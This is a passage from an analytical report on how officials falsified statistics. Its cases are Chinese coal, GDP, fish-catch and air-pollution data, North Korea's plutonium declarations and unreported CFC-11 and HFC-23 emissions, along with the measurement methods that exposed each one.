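The low figures also did little to help China meet its main climate pledge at the time, which was to cut emissions per unit of GDP by a percentage of the 2005 level. The revision raised coal energy use by 12 to 14 percent in every year from 2005, so the baseline rose about as much as the later figures. However, the old data made China's total emissions look smaller, which was presumably convenient in negotiations.

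On this evidence, the bureau misreported coal use because it was slow to fix a known weakness in its surveys. Some mines and factories further down the reporting chain probably concealed their coal on purpose. Nobody has produced a document showing that the bureau had the higher national figure before the census, whereas Soviet ministry staff did have the true whale catch figures.

A steady undercount also distorts trends less than totals. Korsbakken and colleagues found that revisions changed annual growth rates by 0.38 percentage points on average, and that 11 of the 32 revised rates went down. But small revisions matter when growth is near zero. In February 2015 the bureau reported that coal use had fallen by 2.9 percent in 2014, and the IEA estimated that China's emissions had fallen by 1.5 percent. In later data, coal use was nearly flat in energy terms, and Korsbakken and colleagues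 estimated that emissions had risen by 0.8 percent.

### How much carbon Chinese coal contains

While China's coal totals were being revised upward, Liu and colleagues published new measurements of the carbon in Chinese coal in August 2015 and concluded that existing estimates of the country's emissions were up to 14 percent too high. Emissions depend on both the amount of coal burned and its carbon content, so the two corrections partly offset each other. Suppose an inventory assumes that a country burns 100 tonnes of coal, each containing 0.6 tonnes of carbon, for a total of 60 tonnes of carbon. If each tonne of coal really contains 0.5 tonnes of carbon, the total falls to 50. If the country also burned 117 tonnes of coal rather than 100, the total rises to 58.5.

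The two corrections can therefore largely cancel out. The Melbourne researchers found that China's emissions were within the range of existing estimates with either the old or the new coal data. An inventory that had already assumed too much carbon per tonne of coal might need little change, or even a downward revision.

Other scientists challenged the methods of Liu and colleagues, especially their value for the carbon in a tonne of coal. Korsbakken and colleagues avoided most of this dispute by using carbon per unit of energy. Ash and moisture lower both the carbon and the energy in a tonne of coal, so this ratio changes little. Liu and colleagues' value for it was within 0.1 percent of the one in the Chinese government's inventory.

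### The fourth and fifth censuses

The fourth economic census, for 2018, led to much smaller revisions. *Assessment to China's recent emission pattern shifts* (Guan, Shan and colleagues, 2021) reports that they raised each year's coal consumption figure for 2014 to 2017 by between 0.9 and 2.0 percent, and estimated CO2 emissions by an average of 0.3 percent. The paper interprets the small changes as a sign that the statistics were improving. But the gap between provincial and national figures had returned, and in 2019 the provinces' emissions added up to 10.88 billion tonnes, 11.1 percent more than the national figure.

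The other gap, between coal supply and consumption, has also widened again. CEIC's *China Coal Balance Sheet*, which republishes the bureau's data, shows a gap of 165 million tonnes in 2022 and 199 million in 2023, the highest in the series as it now stands. That is about 4 percent of consumption, compared with nearly 8 percent in the original figures for 2012. The fifth census covered 2023, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 1)* lists energy use among its subjects, so a large gap for that year is surprising unless the bureau calculated the figure before it had the census results.

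The fifth census also led the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) to raise its 2023 GDP figure by 2.7 percent, partly because of a new method for valuing housing. A larger GDP lowers emissions per unit of GDP even if coal consumption does not fall.

### The carbon-intensity measure of 2026

Carbon intensity is CO2 emissions divided by GDP. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to cut it by 18 percent, but the bureau's annual reports added up to a cut of 12.4 percent. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, conceded that the targets had become "more challenging" and blamed the pandemic and trade tensions. The next five-year plan, published in March 2026, put the cut for 2021 to 2025 at 17.7 percent.

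Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, calculated how much emissions grew under each of the two figures for the cut in carbon intensity. Emissions equal carbon intensity times GDP, and China's GDP grew by about 30 percent over the five years. If carbon intensity fell by 12.4 percent, emissions grew by 14 percent (1.30 × 0.876 = 1.14). If it fell by 17.7 percent, emissions grew by only 7 percent (1.30 × 0.823 = 1.07). The difference is about 730 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

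The government did not announce a new method, but a footnote in the bureau's latest communiqué refers to emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". The old measure covered all fossil fuels, including those that chemical plants use as raw material, and left out the CO2 that cement kilns release from limestone. Myllyvirta infers that the new measure includes cement and other industrial processes but excludes fuels used as raw material. Both changes help China's figures, because cement production fell by 30 percent while the chemical industry grew quickly.

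A change of scope can be legitimate, since carbon stored in a plastic pipe has not entered the air and counting cement makes the measure more complete. But Myllyvirta could explain only part of the difference this way. He started with the rise of 1,430 million tonnes on the old measure, subtracted 300 million for cement and 100 million for carbon stored in products, and added 60 million for burning waste plastic and making metals. After rounding, this gave a rise of about 1,070 million tonnes, whereas the new official figure implies a rise of 690 million, which leaves 380 million tonnes with no known explanation.

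He suspects the chemical industry. When a plant turns coal into olefins, the building blocks of plastics, only about 30 percent of the carbon stays in the product and the rest escapes as CO2. If the new measure excludes coal used as raw material and nobody fully records the plant's emissions, that CO2 is missing from the total. China's official inventories are consistent with this. Between 2018 and 2021, the use of fossil fuels as raw material grew by 29 percent, but reported emissions from chemical processes grew by only 13 percent.

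Carbon Brief, the climate website that published the analysis, asked the statistics bureau and the environment ministry for comment, but the article includes no reply from either. Ryna Cui, a researcher at the University of Maryland who was not involved, agreed that the changes were "unclear" and said that limited data made them hard to verify. She thought the coverage of China's climate goals was generally improving, but warned that using different definitions to set a target and to track progress leaves "room for manipulation".

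The UN climate rules let China define its own measure, so the change may be creative accounting rather than falsification, and no evidence has emerged of why officials made it. It is still more suspicious than the 2015 revision, because it turned a clear failure into a near miss after the five years were over. It also makes China's pledge for 2030, a cut of more than 65 percent from the 2005 level, easier to meet, because emissions can now rise after 2025 when the old measure would have required them to fall. China's first transparency report under the Paris Agreement, in 2024, confirmed the old definition. Its second, due by the end of 2026, should explain the new one.

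## How performance targets lead officials to falsify statistics

The evidence that Chinese officials falsify figures to help their careers is much stronger for economic output, fish catches and air quality than for coal. For the first three, local officials supplied the numbers that their superiors used to judge them. A performance target is a number that superiors use to reward or punish officials or firms.

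### When a false report pays

Suppose a mayor earns a promotion worth 100,000 yuan by reporting economic growth of 8 percent, and the city really grew by 6 percent. If the mayor reports 8 percent and an auditor finds out, the punishment costs the mayor 500,000 yuan. Lying pays if the reward R exceeds the punishment C multiplied by the probability p of getting caught:

R > p × C

The mayor gains by lying only if the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent, the point at which the expected cost equals the 100,000 yuan gain. The expected cost is 50,000 yuan at a 10 percent chance, so the mayor lies, but it rises to 150,000 yuan at 30 percent, so the mayor tells the truth.

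Large lies are usually easier to spot than small ones. If each invented point of growth adds 4 percentage points to the chance of getting caught, the mayor will invent up to 5 points. With a target of 8 percent, a mayor whose city grew by 6 percent reports 8, but one whose city grew by 1 percent admits to missing the target. False reports should therefore cluster at the target and come mostly from places that narrowly missed it. The model describes only the temptation to lie, which some officials would resist whatever the reward.

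The temptation to falsify results grows when superiors base each target on the last reported result, as Soviet planners often did with whaling fleets, whose bonuses depended on the plan. In the table, a city's output starts at 100 and grows by 6 percent a year, but the mayor always reports a figure 8 percent higher than the last one reported.

| Year | True output | Reported output | Exaggeration | Growth the mayor would have to report to return to the truth |
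|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.0 | 108.0 | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 112.4 | 116.6 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 119.1 | 126.0 | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 126.2 | 136.0 | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 133.8 | 146.9 | 9.8% | −1.6% |

By the third year, the exaggeration is large enough that the chance of getting caught passes 20 percent, and the year's reward alone no longer justifies the lie. But telling the truth has also become harder. In the fifth year, a mayor who went back to accurate figures would have to report a recession in a city that had grown by 6 percent. A successor can admit the exaggeration much more easily, by blaming the predecessor.

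### Provincial GDP

In January 2017 Chen Qiufa, the governor of Liaoning, a province in China's north-eastern rust belt, told its legislature that cities and counties had falsified fiscal revenue and other data from 2011 to 2014. They had overstated revenue by about 20 percent overall and reported double the true amount in some counties, according to Caixin Global's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). SHINE's *Liaoning lies expose woes of collecting financial data* reports that central inspectors had warned the province about data fraud in 2014.

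Chen could blame others for the false figures, because he had taken over the provincial government in 2015 and the province's former party chief had fallen in a vote-rigging scandal in 2016. He also had something to gain from admitting to them, since a province that exaggerates its revenue looks less in need of help. Wu (2017), in *Liaoning admits to falsifying data*, quotes a National Audit Office document saying that the deception had affected fiscal transfers, the money that Beijing passes to the provinces.

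*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that the problem extended beyond Liaoning. Local statistics bureaus formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide their staff's promotions. In the late 1990s the Communist Party began to evaluate local officials partly on economic growth. From 2003 the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national figure, and the excess, all of it in industry, settled at about 5 percent of GDP. The national bureau was evidently lowering the provinces' figures, and the economists wanted to know whether it lowered them enough.

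Value-added tax offers a check on China's official industrial figures. Local governments had to hand most of this tax to Beijing, so inventing receipts would have cost them money. Between 2007 and 2016, the tax collected from industry fell from 12.9 to 9.3 percent of reported industrial output. If the tax grew in line with true output, the official figures overstated industrial growth by about 3.4 percentage points a year after 2009. Industry made up about a third of the economy, so correcting the overstatement lowers overall growth by about 1.1 points a year. With corrections for trade and construction as well, average overall growth from 2010 to 2016, before adjusting for inflation, falls from 11.50 to 9.65 percent.

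A second method gave a smaller correction. The economists measured how provincial industrial output had moved with indicators such as electricity use, rail freight and foreign trade before 2008, and used that relationship to predict later output. One version gave average growth of 10.88 percent. David Dollar, an economist whose comment appears with the paper, traced the gap between the two methods to 2010 and 2011, when changes in tax exemptions for exporters may have reduced tax receipts. For 2012 to 2016, the two methods gave an overstatement of 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points a year. Dollar concluded that an overstatement of about one point is well supported, and that estimate seems safer than the paper's headline figure of 1.8.

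The pattern across provinces also fits the model fairly well. Figures from Guangdong and Zhejiang, two rich coastal provinces that could meet their targets honestly, needed almost no correction, while the worst exaggeration was in the north-east and the interior. In another comment on Chen and colleagues' paper, the economist Wei Xiong points out that a province that exaggerates its output owes Beijing more tax. Fast-growing provinces may even under-report, which saves tax and leaves some growth in reserve for a bad year.

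Confessions are not fully reliable either. Liaoning's GDP figure for 2016 was about 22 percent lower than the one it had published for 2015, but the tax method implied that the 2015 figure was only about 9 percent too high. Liaoning had also admitted inflating tax revenue, which could have made this method underestimate the exaggeration. Xiong suggests that new leaders may also have overstated the old fraud to get more money from Beijing.

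### Fish catches reported to the UN

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) keeps the only global statistics on fish catches and must generally rely on the figures governments send it, even when it doubts them. To check those figures, Watson and Pauly (2001), in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, mapped the world's catches in half-degree cells and predicted the catch in different regions from conditions such as depth and the presence of coral reefs. According to Newsweek (2002), the predictions were accurate in most places, but China's official catch was much higher than predicted. Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions* reports that Chinese waters cover about 1 percent of the world's water surface but accounted for 40 percent of the gap between reported and corrected catches.

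China's figures were large enough to change the global trend. Official totals showed the world's catch rising gradually, but the corrected totals had been falling since 1988, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. Richard Grainger, who ran the FAO's fisheries data unit, said in Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* that the discrepancies mattered mainly for China's own coastal fisheries, because the country exported little food fish. The marine biologist Jane Lubchenco replied that they had "totally distorted the picture". Lubchenco's argument is stronger, because anyone who used the world total to judge whether fishing was sustainable would have reached the wrong answer.

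The evidence that targets led to false reporting is weaker for fish catches than for GDP. Pauly connected the reported catches to the production targets that leaders set, and *The Marine Fisheries of China*, the background report to the paper, cites similar over-reporting in other kinds of food production. But the over-reporting was inferred from predicted catches, not counted ones, and some of the error was probably carelessness. An official told Newsweek that some catch reports might be "based on a feeling". When his office asked local agencies whether their numbers were real, they said yes, "but we have no proof."

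Beijing responded to the exaggeration with a policy of zero growth in catches, which removed the reward for reporting more fish each year. However, officials who simply report the target will now report a flat catch, so flat figures do not show that reporting has become accurate.

### Blue-sky days

For air pollution, researchers know the exact formula that rewarded officials. From 2000, China required 113 cities to report a daily air pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the scoring rule for 2006 to 2010. A city earned up to 20 points in its environmental assessment, depending on its share p of blue-sky days. It got nothing below 30 percent, full marks above 85 percent, and in between

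20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

A city with 270 blue-sky days a year (74 percent) scored 16 points, and each extra day added about 0.1 points. Changing a reading from 101 to 99 added a blue-sky day and so raised the score, but changing one from 180 to 150 did not.

The American consultant Steven Andrews noticed this pattern in the published data. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reports that in Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the limit and none just over it. Ghanem and Zhang tested the pattern formally, using ten years of daily data that included confidential pollutant concentrations. In unmanipulated data, readings just below the limit should be about as common as readings just above it. A city can close factories to get more clean days, but it can't control the wind well enough to stop pollution exactly at the limit.

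Sixty-one cities, or 55 percent of those tested, had a suspicious drop in the number of PM10 readings just above the limit. PM10 means particles up to 10 micrometres across. Chance would have produced such a drop in five or six cities. PM10 usually decided whether a day counted as blue. The researchers found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided it. Suspicious reporting was also more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents could not easily see that a reading was false. Officials seem to have falsified readings when a small change could make a day count as blue and they were unlikely to be caught.

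This test misses a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a gap. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of its reported blue-sky days each year, but this estimate also covers only manipulation around the limit.

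### Automatic monitors

Between 2012 and 2014, China connected the cities' monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time. Until then, local environmental bureaus had collected the data and submitted it without validation, so they could leave out hours of high pollution or report lower readings than the stations had recorded.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the exact date of the change in 123 cities with 654 stations and compared the readings just before and after it. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, and the increase lasted. The average after the change was 99.5 micrograms, so the old reports left out about a third of the pollution.

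The switch comes close to an experiment on tamper-resistant measurement. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments and method, but local officials had less control over the data. Satellite readings of haze did not jump on the switch dates, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The central government set deadlines for the switch instead of assigning dates at random, as a true experiment would. Half of the cities in the first wave switched early and could have picked a clean season, but that would have made the jump in reported PM10 look smaller. In a replication published in *Replication*, Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024) found a small break in the satellite data for some of the stations and judged that it did not invalidate the result.

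The jump doesn't measure falsification alone, because the minimum number of hourly readings for a daily PM10 average rose from 12 to 20 at the same time. A city that had blamed faulty equipment and discarded the readings from its worst hours may have stayed within the old rule, in which case its low figures were creative accounting rather than falsification.

Greenstone and colleagues made separate estimates for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. In 12 of those, it exceeded 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. After the change, people searched online much more for face masks and air filters, though this may be partly because the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution. The false figures had probably led some residents to protect themselves too little.

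### Contracts for the monitors' operators

Automating the air-quality stations protected the data once the instruments had produced it, so people tampered with the air going in instead. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and elsewhere people commonly sprayed water near the sensors. In 2016 China's environment ministry transferred the stations from local governments to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself.

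Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to buy other goods and services from the firm that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After a contract, the stations reported less pollution while satellite readings stayed the same. By a rough calculation, this cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the improvement the reform had brought in those cities.

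The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders would be 57 or younger at the next round of promotions. Leaders who would be 58 or older were no longer eligible, and their cities showed no effect. This is unusually direct evidence for the incentive model, because both groups worked under the same rules but only the younger leaders could still be promoted.

Fisman and colleagues found that after these contracts, cities penalised fewer firms for air pollution within 15 kilometres of a station. This is hard to reconcile with another possible explanation for the lower station readings, that cities really cleaned the air right around the stations and the satellite data were too coarse to show it.

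### Real improvement and honest error

Targets also change what officials do. Xiong argues that competition between local leaders greatly stimulated China's growth, because they built roads and other infrastructure to win promotion. Even the lowest estimate by Chen and colleagues puts growth at almost 10 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Satellite data also suggest that China's air became cleaner between 2011 and 2016, although the reported PM10 figures rose in 2012 and 2013 as more stations switched to automatic reporting. Abolishing the targets might have reduced falsification but left the air dirtier.

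Career incentives to exaggerate cannot explain every discrepancy. In the mid-1990s, for example, the provinces' GDP figures added up to 4 to 6 percent less than the national figure. At a discussion of the GDP paper, the economist Eswar Prasad argued that official statistics might undercount services, which would offset some of the exaggeration in industry.

### Stricter enforcement in 2025 and 2026

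China has mostly tried to make falsification riskier. Since 2012 large firms have entered their figures directly into a national database, although local governments can still skew them. After Liaoning's confession, the national bureau planned to take over the calculation of provincial GDP by 2020, according to Asia Times (2017). China also amended its statistics law in 2024. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the bureau promises to consolidate the GDP reform and pursue more major fraud cases, according to 王's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *《统计改革发展“十五五”规划》发布*.

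Tougher rules for firms that commit serious statistical violations took effect on 1 December 2026. The authorities now publish the names of such firms for one to three years instead of one, and a firm must wait a year instead of six months before it can apply to restore its standing, according to 每经网's *国家统计局公布修订后的《统计严重失信企业信用管理办法》* (2026). These penalties fall on firms, so they may do little to deter a local official who pressures a firm to lie.

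China's Communist Party has also begun a campaign to teach officials a "correct view of political performance". *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes three cases that the party publicised in June 2026. In one, the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan using 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had received for free. The companies paid the city for the land, and the city recorded the payments as revenue, then returned the money as compensation. One plot went through this cycle 18 times. Because the companies did pay, checking their payments against the city's receipts would have shown no discrepancy.

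## Two declarations contradicted by physical samples: North Korean plutonium and CFC-11

Physical samples are harder to fake than payment records like Nanning's. In 1992 plutonium residues conflicted with North Korea's first report to the IAEA, and in 2018 air measurements conflicted with national reports that production of the banned gas CFC-11 had ended.

### North Korea's first report

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), it took more than six years. On 4 May 1992, North Korea sent the agency its first report on its nuclear material, in which it declared a small amount of separated plutonium.

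Reactors turn part of their uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, leaving radioactive waste. North Korean officials said that their unfinished plant at Yongbyon had done this only once, in spring 1990, with a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. The officials also mentioned a few grams from an experiment in the 1970s.

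### Dating the plutonium

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also swabbed the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handle purified plutonium.

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. A sample contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years, and about 16 after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in spring 1990, every sample from mid-1992 should have contained around 10 or 11 per 100. According to Albright, the results instead indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

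The dates alone did not prove that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. Imperfect purification leaves some americium behind, which makes a sample look too old, and purifying the same batch again gives it a later date.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Chemical separation does not change that share, so the traces of plutonium in the waste should have matched the separated plutonium, but they did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't match (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other plutonium that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. The isotopes also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

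North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for differences between fuel rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box results. North Korea later called the inconsistencies a "deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff (DPRK, 1995).

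The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. IAEA inspectors considered two scenarios. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from its Soviet-supplied research reactor, the undeclared plutonium was a few tens of grams at most. If it had reprocessed more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, the amount could be several kilograms. Drawing on intelligence as well as inspections, Albright thought North Korea might have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He cautioned that such estimates may be too high, because analysts do not want to underestimate.

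### The refused inspections

The missing waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

Satellite photographs showed two places near the plant where North Korea might have put the waste. One was an outdoor site that looked like a standard Soviet waste store until someone covered it with earth and planted trees. The other was a building, once connected to the plant by trenches, that had two storeys in early pictures but one in later pictures because builders had piled soil around the lower floor. Inspectors had visited this building in September 1992, before the agency received the photographs, but they saw a one-storey building under military control and had no equipment for finding a basement.

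North Korea refused to let them see the basement or the outdoor site, and on 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the agency's usual access. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that both places were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT.

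On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance. The board based the finding on North Korea's refusal of access, so it did not have to decide whether anyone had lied or how much plutonium was missing. The board also declared that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The Security Council responded by inviting North Korea to comply, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

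The agency had one more chance to work out the reactor's history. Fuel rods taken from known positions in the core would have shown whether the fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986, as North Korea claimed. But in May 1994 North Korea began unloading the core quickly and did not let inspectors select rods. It later offered samples from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where in the core a rod had been.

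That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the programme, and the agreement postponed inspection of the waste sites by at least five years. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA reported in September 2022 that it had had no access to Yongbyon since April 2009. The agency has never established whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

### The Additional Protocol

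Iraq's secret weapons programme had shown a different weakness in the inspection system. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while part of the programme ran in other buildings on the same site. Iraq's declarations were largely correct but badly incomplete. In North Korea, samples from a declared plant revealed that something was missing, but to look for it the agency had to demand a special inspection, which it had never done at an undeclared site. Fischer calls the procedure "very confrontational", since the request amounts to an accusation.

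In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The state must then declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can take swipe samples and can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already inspecting the site. Under these rules, a request to see the basement at Yongbyon would have been much closer to routine.

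But states can decline the protocol, and North Korea has never adopted it. Visits under the protocol are also a small part of the agency's work. Hiroshima for Peace counts 140 in one period around 2022, compared with 2,262 ordinary inspections.

### CFC-11 and the one-box formula

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. They report any remaining production to the treaty's secretariat, and the reported totals were 300 tonnes for 2012 and 100 tonnes for 2014. Emissions continue after production stops because old foam leaks. Foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, and emissions should fall as that amount shrinks.

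*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen, based on air measurements from twelve remote sites between Greenland and the South Pole. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

The simplest way to turn these measurements into emissions is to treat the whole atmosphere as one box:

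emissions = yearly change in the atmospheric total + (atmospheric total ÷ lifetime)

The second term is the amount that natural processes destroy each year. Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years, which means a little under 2 percent of the CFC-11 disappears annually. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must make up the difference. The table applies the formula, taking 1 ppt measured at the surface to equal about 23,000 tonnes in the atmosphere.

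| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (approximate) | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Total in the atmosphere | 5,680,000 t | 5,290,000 t |
| Destroyed per year | 98,800 t | 92,000 t |
| Change in the total per year | −48,300 t | −23,000 t |
| Emissions per year | 50,500 t | 69,000 t |

Montzka and colleagues modelled the atmosphere as three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. They estimated CFC-11 emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

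Uncertainty about CFC-11's lifetime affects the estimated rise in emissions much less than their estimated level. With a lifetime of 52 years, the one-box estimates become 61,000 and 79,000 tonnes, but the difference between them barely changes.

### Other explanations for the rise

Changes in air circulation are the most serious alternative explanation. If less CFC-11 reaches the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, its concentration falls more slowly even without new emissions. In detailed simulations, this could explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that.

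Faster leaks from old foam also seemed unlikely. For the reported production to be right, the share of the stock escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. If the demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

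The unreported production may have started before 2012. Scientists had expected the concentration to fall faster after 2002 as the foam stock ran down, but it did not. An error in the estimated leak rate could also explain this.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring global averages but poor for finding a source, because the air has mixed by the time it reaches them. But Montzka and colleagues found one clue at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, autumn air rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Before then, the concentrations had not risen together.

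*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements from two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The CFC-11 concentration spikes briefly when polluted air passes over a station, and these spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, so that they could work out which emissions would best explain the spikes. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* names Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces as the main source.

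Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The origin of the rest is unclear, partly because the monitoring network has large gaps.

### The later fall, and who knew

Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. By the time Rigby and colleagues published, the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal production facilities, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates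 that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the rise.

The drop suggests that enforcement worked once the problem was public, but it doesn't show that the government had known about the factories earlier. Illegal plants don't report their production to a ministry, so officials in Beijing could have reported zero in good faith, much as China's statisticians missed coal from illegal mines. Local officials may have known more. No draft or instruction has come to light showing that anyone in the reporting chain falsified the figure.

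The amount of illegal production is also uncertain, because much of the gas is still inside new foam, where air measurements can't detect it. Estimates of how much it had added to the stock by 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

### HFC-23

The discrepancy is now larger, in relative terms, for HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of CO2 over a century. Factories can capture or destroy it, and since 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries to do so as far as possible. Reported reductions led researchers to expect emissions to fall by almost 90 percent between 2015 and 2017, but its atmospheric concentration kept rising at a record rate, according to the University of Bristol's *Reports of Huge Reductions in This Potent Greenhouse Gas Are Wrong* (2020).

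The one-box formula works especially well for this gas. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel (2025) gives a concentration of 36.8 ppt in 2023, a rise of 0.97 ppt in a year and a lifetime of 228 years. One ppt of HFC-23 corresponds to about 12,400 tonnes, so the amount in the atmosphere grew by 12,000 tonnes while natural processes destroyed 2,000 tonnes. Emissions were therefore about 14,000 tonnes, the same as the published estimate. Even a large error in the lifetime would change this result very little, because nearly all the emitted gas is still in the air.

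For 2024, countries reported 1,003 tonnes of emissions from the factories that the treaty covers, including 938 tonnes from China. *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's technical advisers (TEAP), adds other known sources and reaches a total of 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. But the atmospheric estimate for the same year is 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. Emissions of 3,500 tonnes would have raised the concentration by only about 0.1 ppt a year.

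TEAP cannot explain the gap of roughly 10,000 tonnes and questions whether the national reports are complete. Countries reported generating about 23,800 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, and their figures imply that about 4 percent of it escaped. The atmospheric estimate of emissions equals 59 percent of the amount they reported generating. According to NRDC, eastern and northern China may account for 20 to 50 percent of the gap, so the location of at least half of it is unknown.

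### What outside measurement needs

Outsiders can check a declaration by measurement only if the activity leaves a trace that the reporting party can't easily hide. A factory can't recall CFC-11 that has escaped, although foam can hold the gas for decades before releasing it. Plutonium is easy to hide, but it is much harder to clean every residue from a plant or hide thousands of cubic metres of waste.

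The measurement also needs a baseline. CFC-11's decline slowed by only about 1 ppt a year, in a concentration of more than 200 ppt. Montzka and colleagues could detect this because their laboratory had measured the gas for over two decades and regularly re-tested stored air to check its instruments for drift. The IAEA had no such record for the Yongbyon reactor, which ran for six years before the first inspection.

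Finding the source requires a station downwind of it. A new station needs a host government, and it may also detect the host country's emissions. In November 2026 the Montreal Protocol's members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. On HFC-23, they asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share measurement-based estimates voluntarily.

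## Benford's law and other statistical tests for manipulated data

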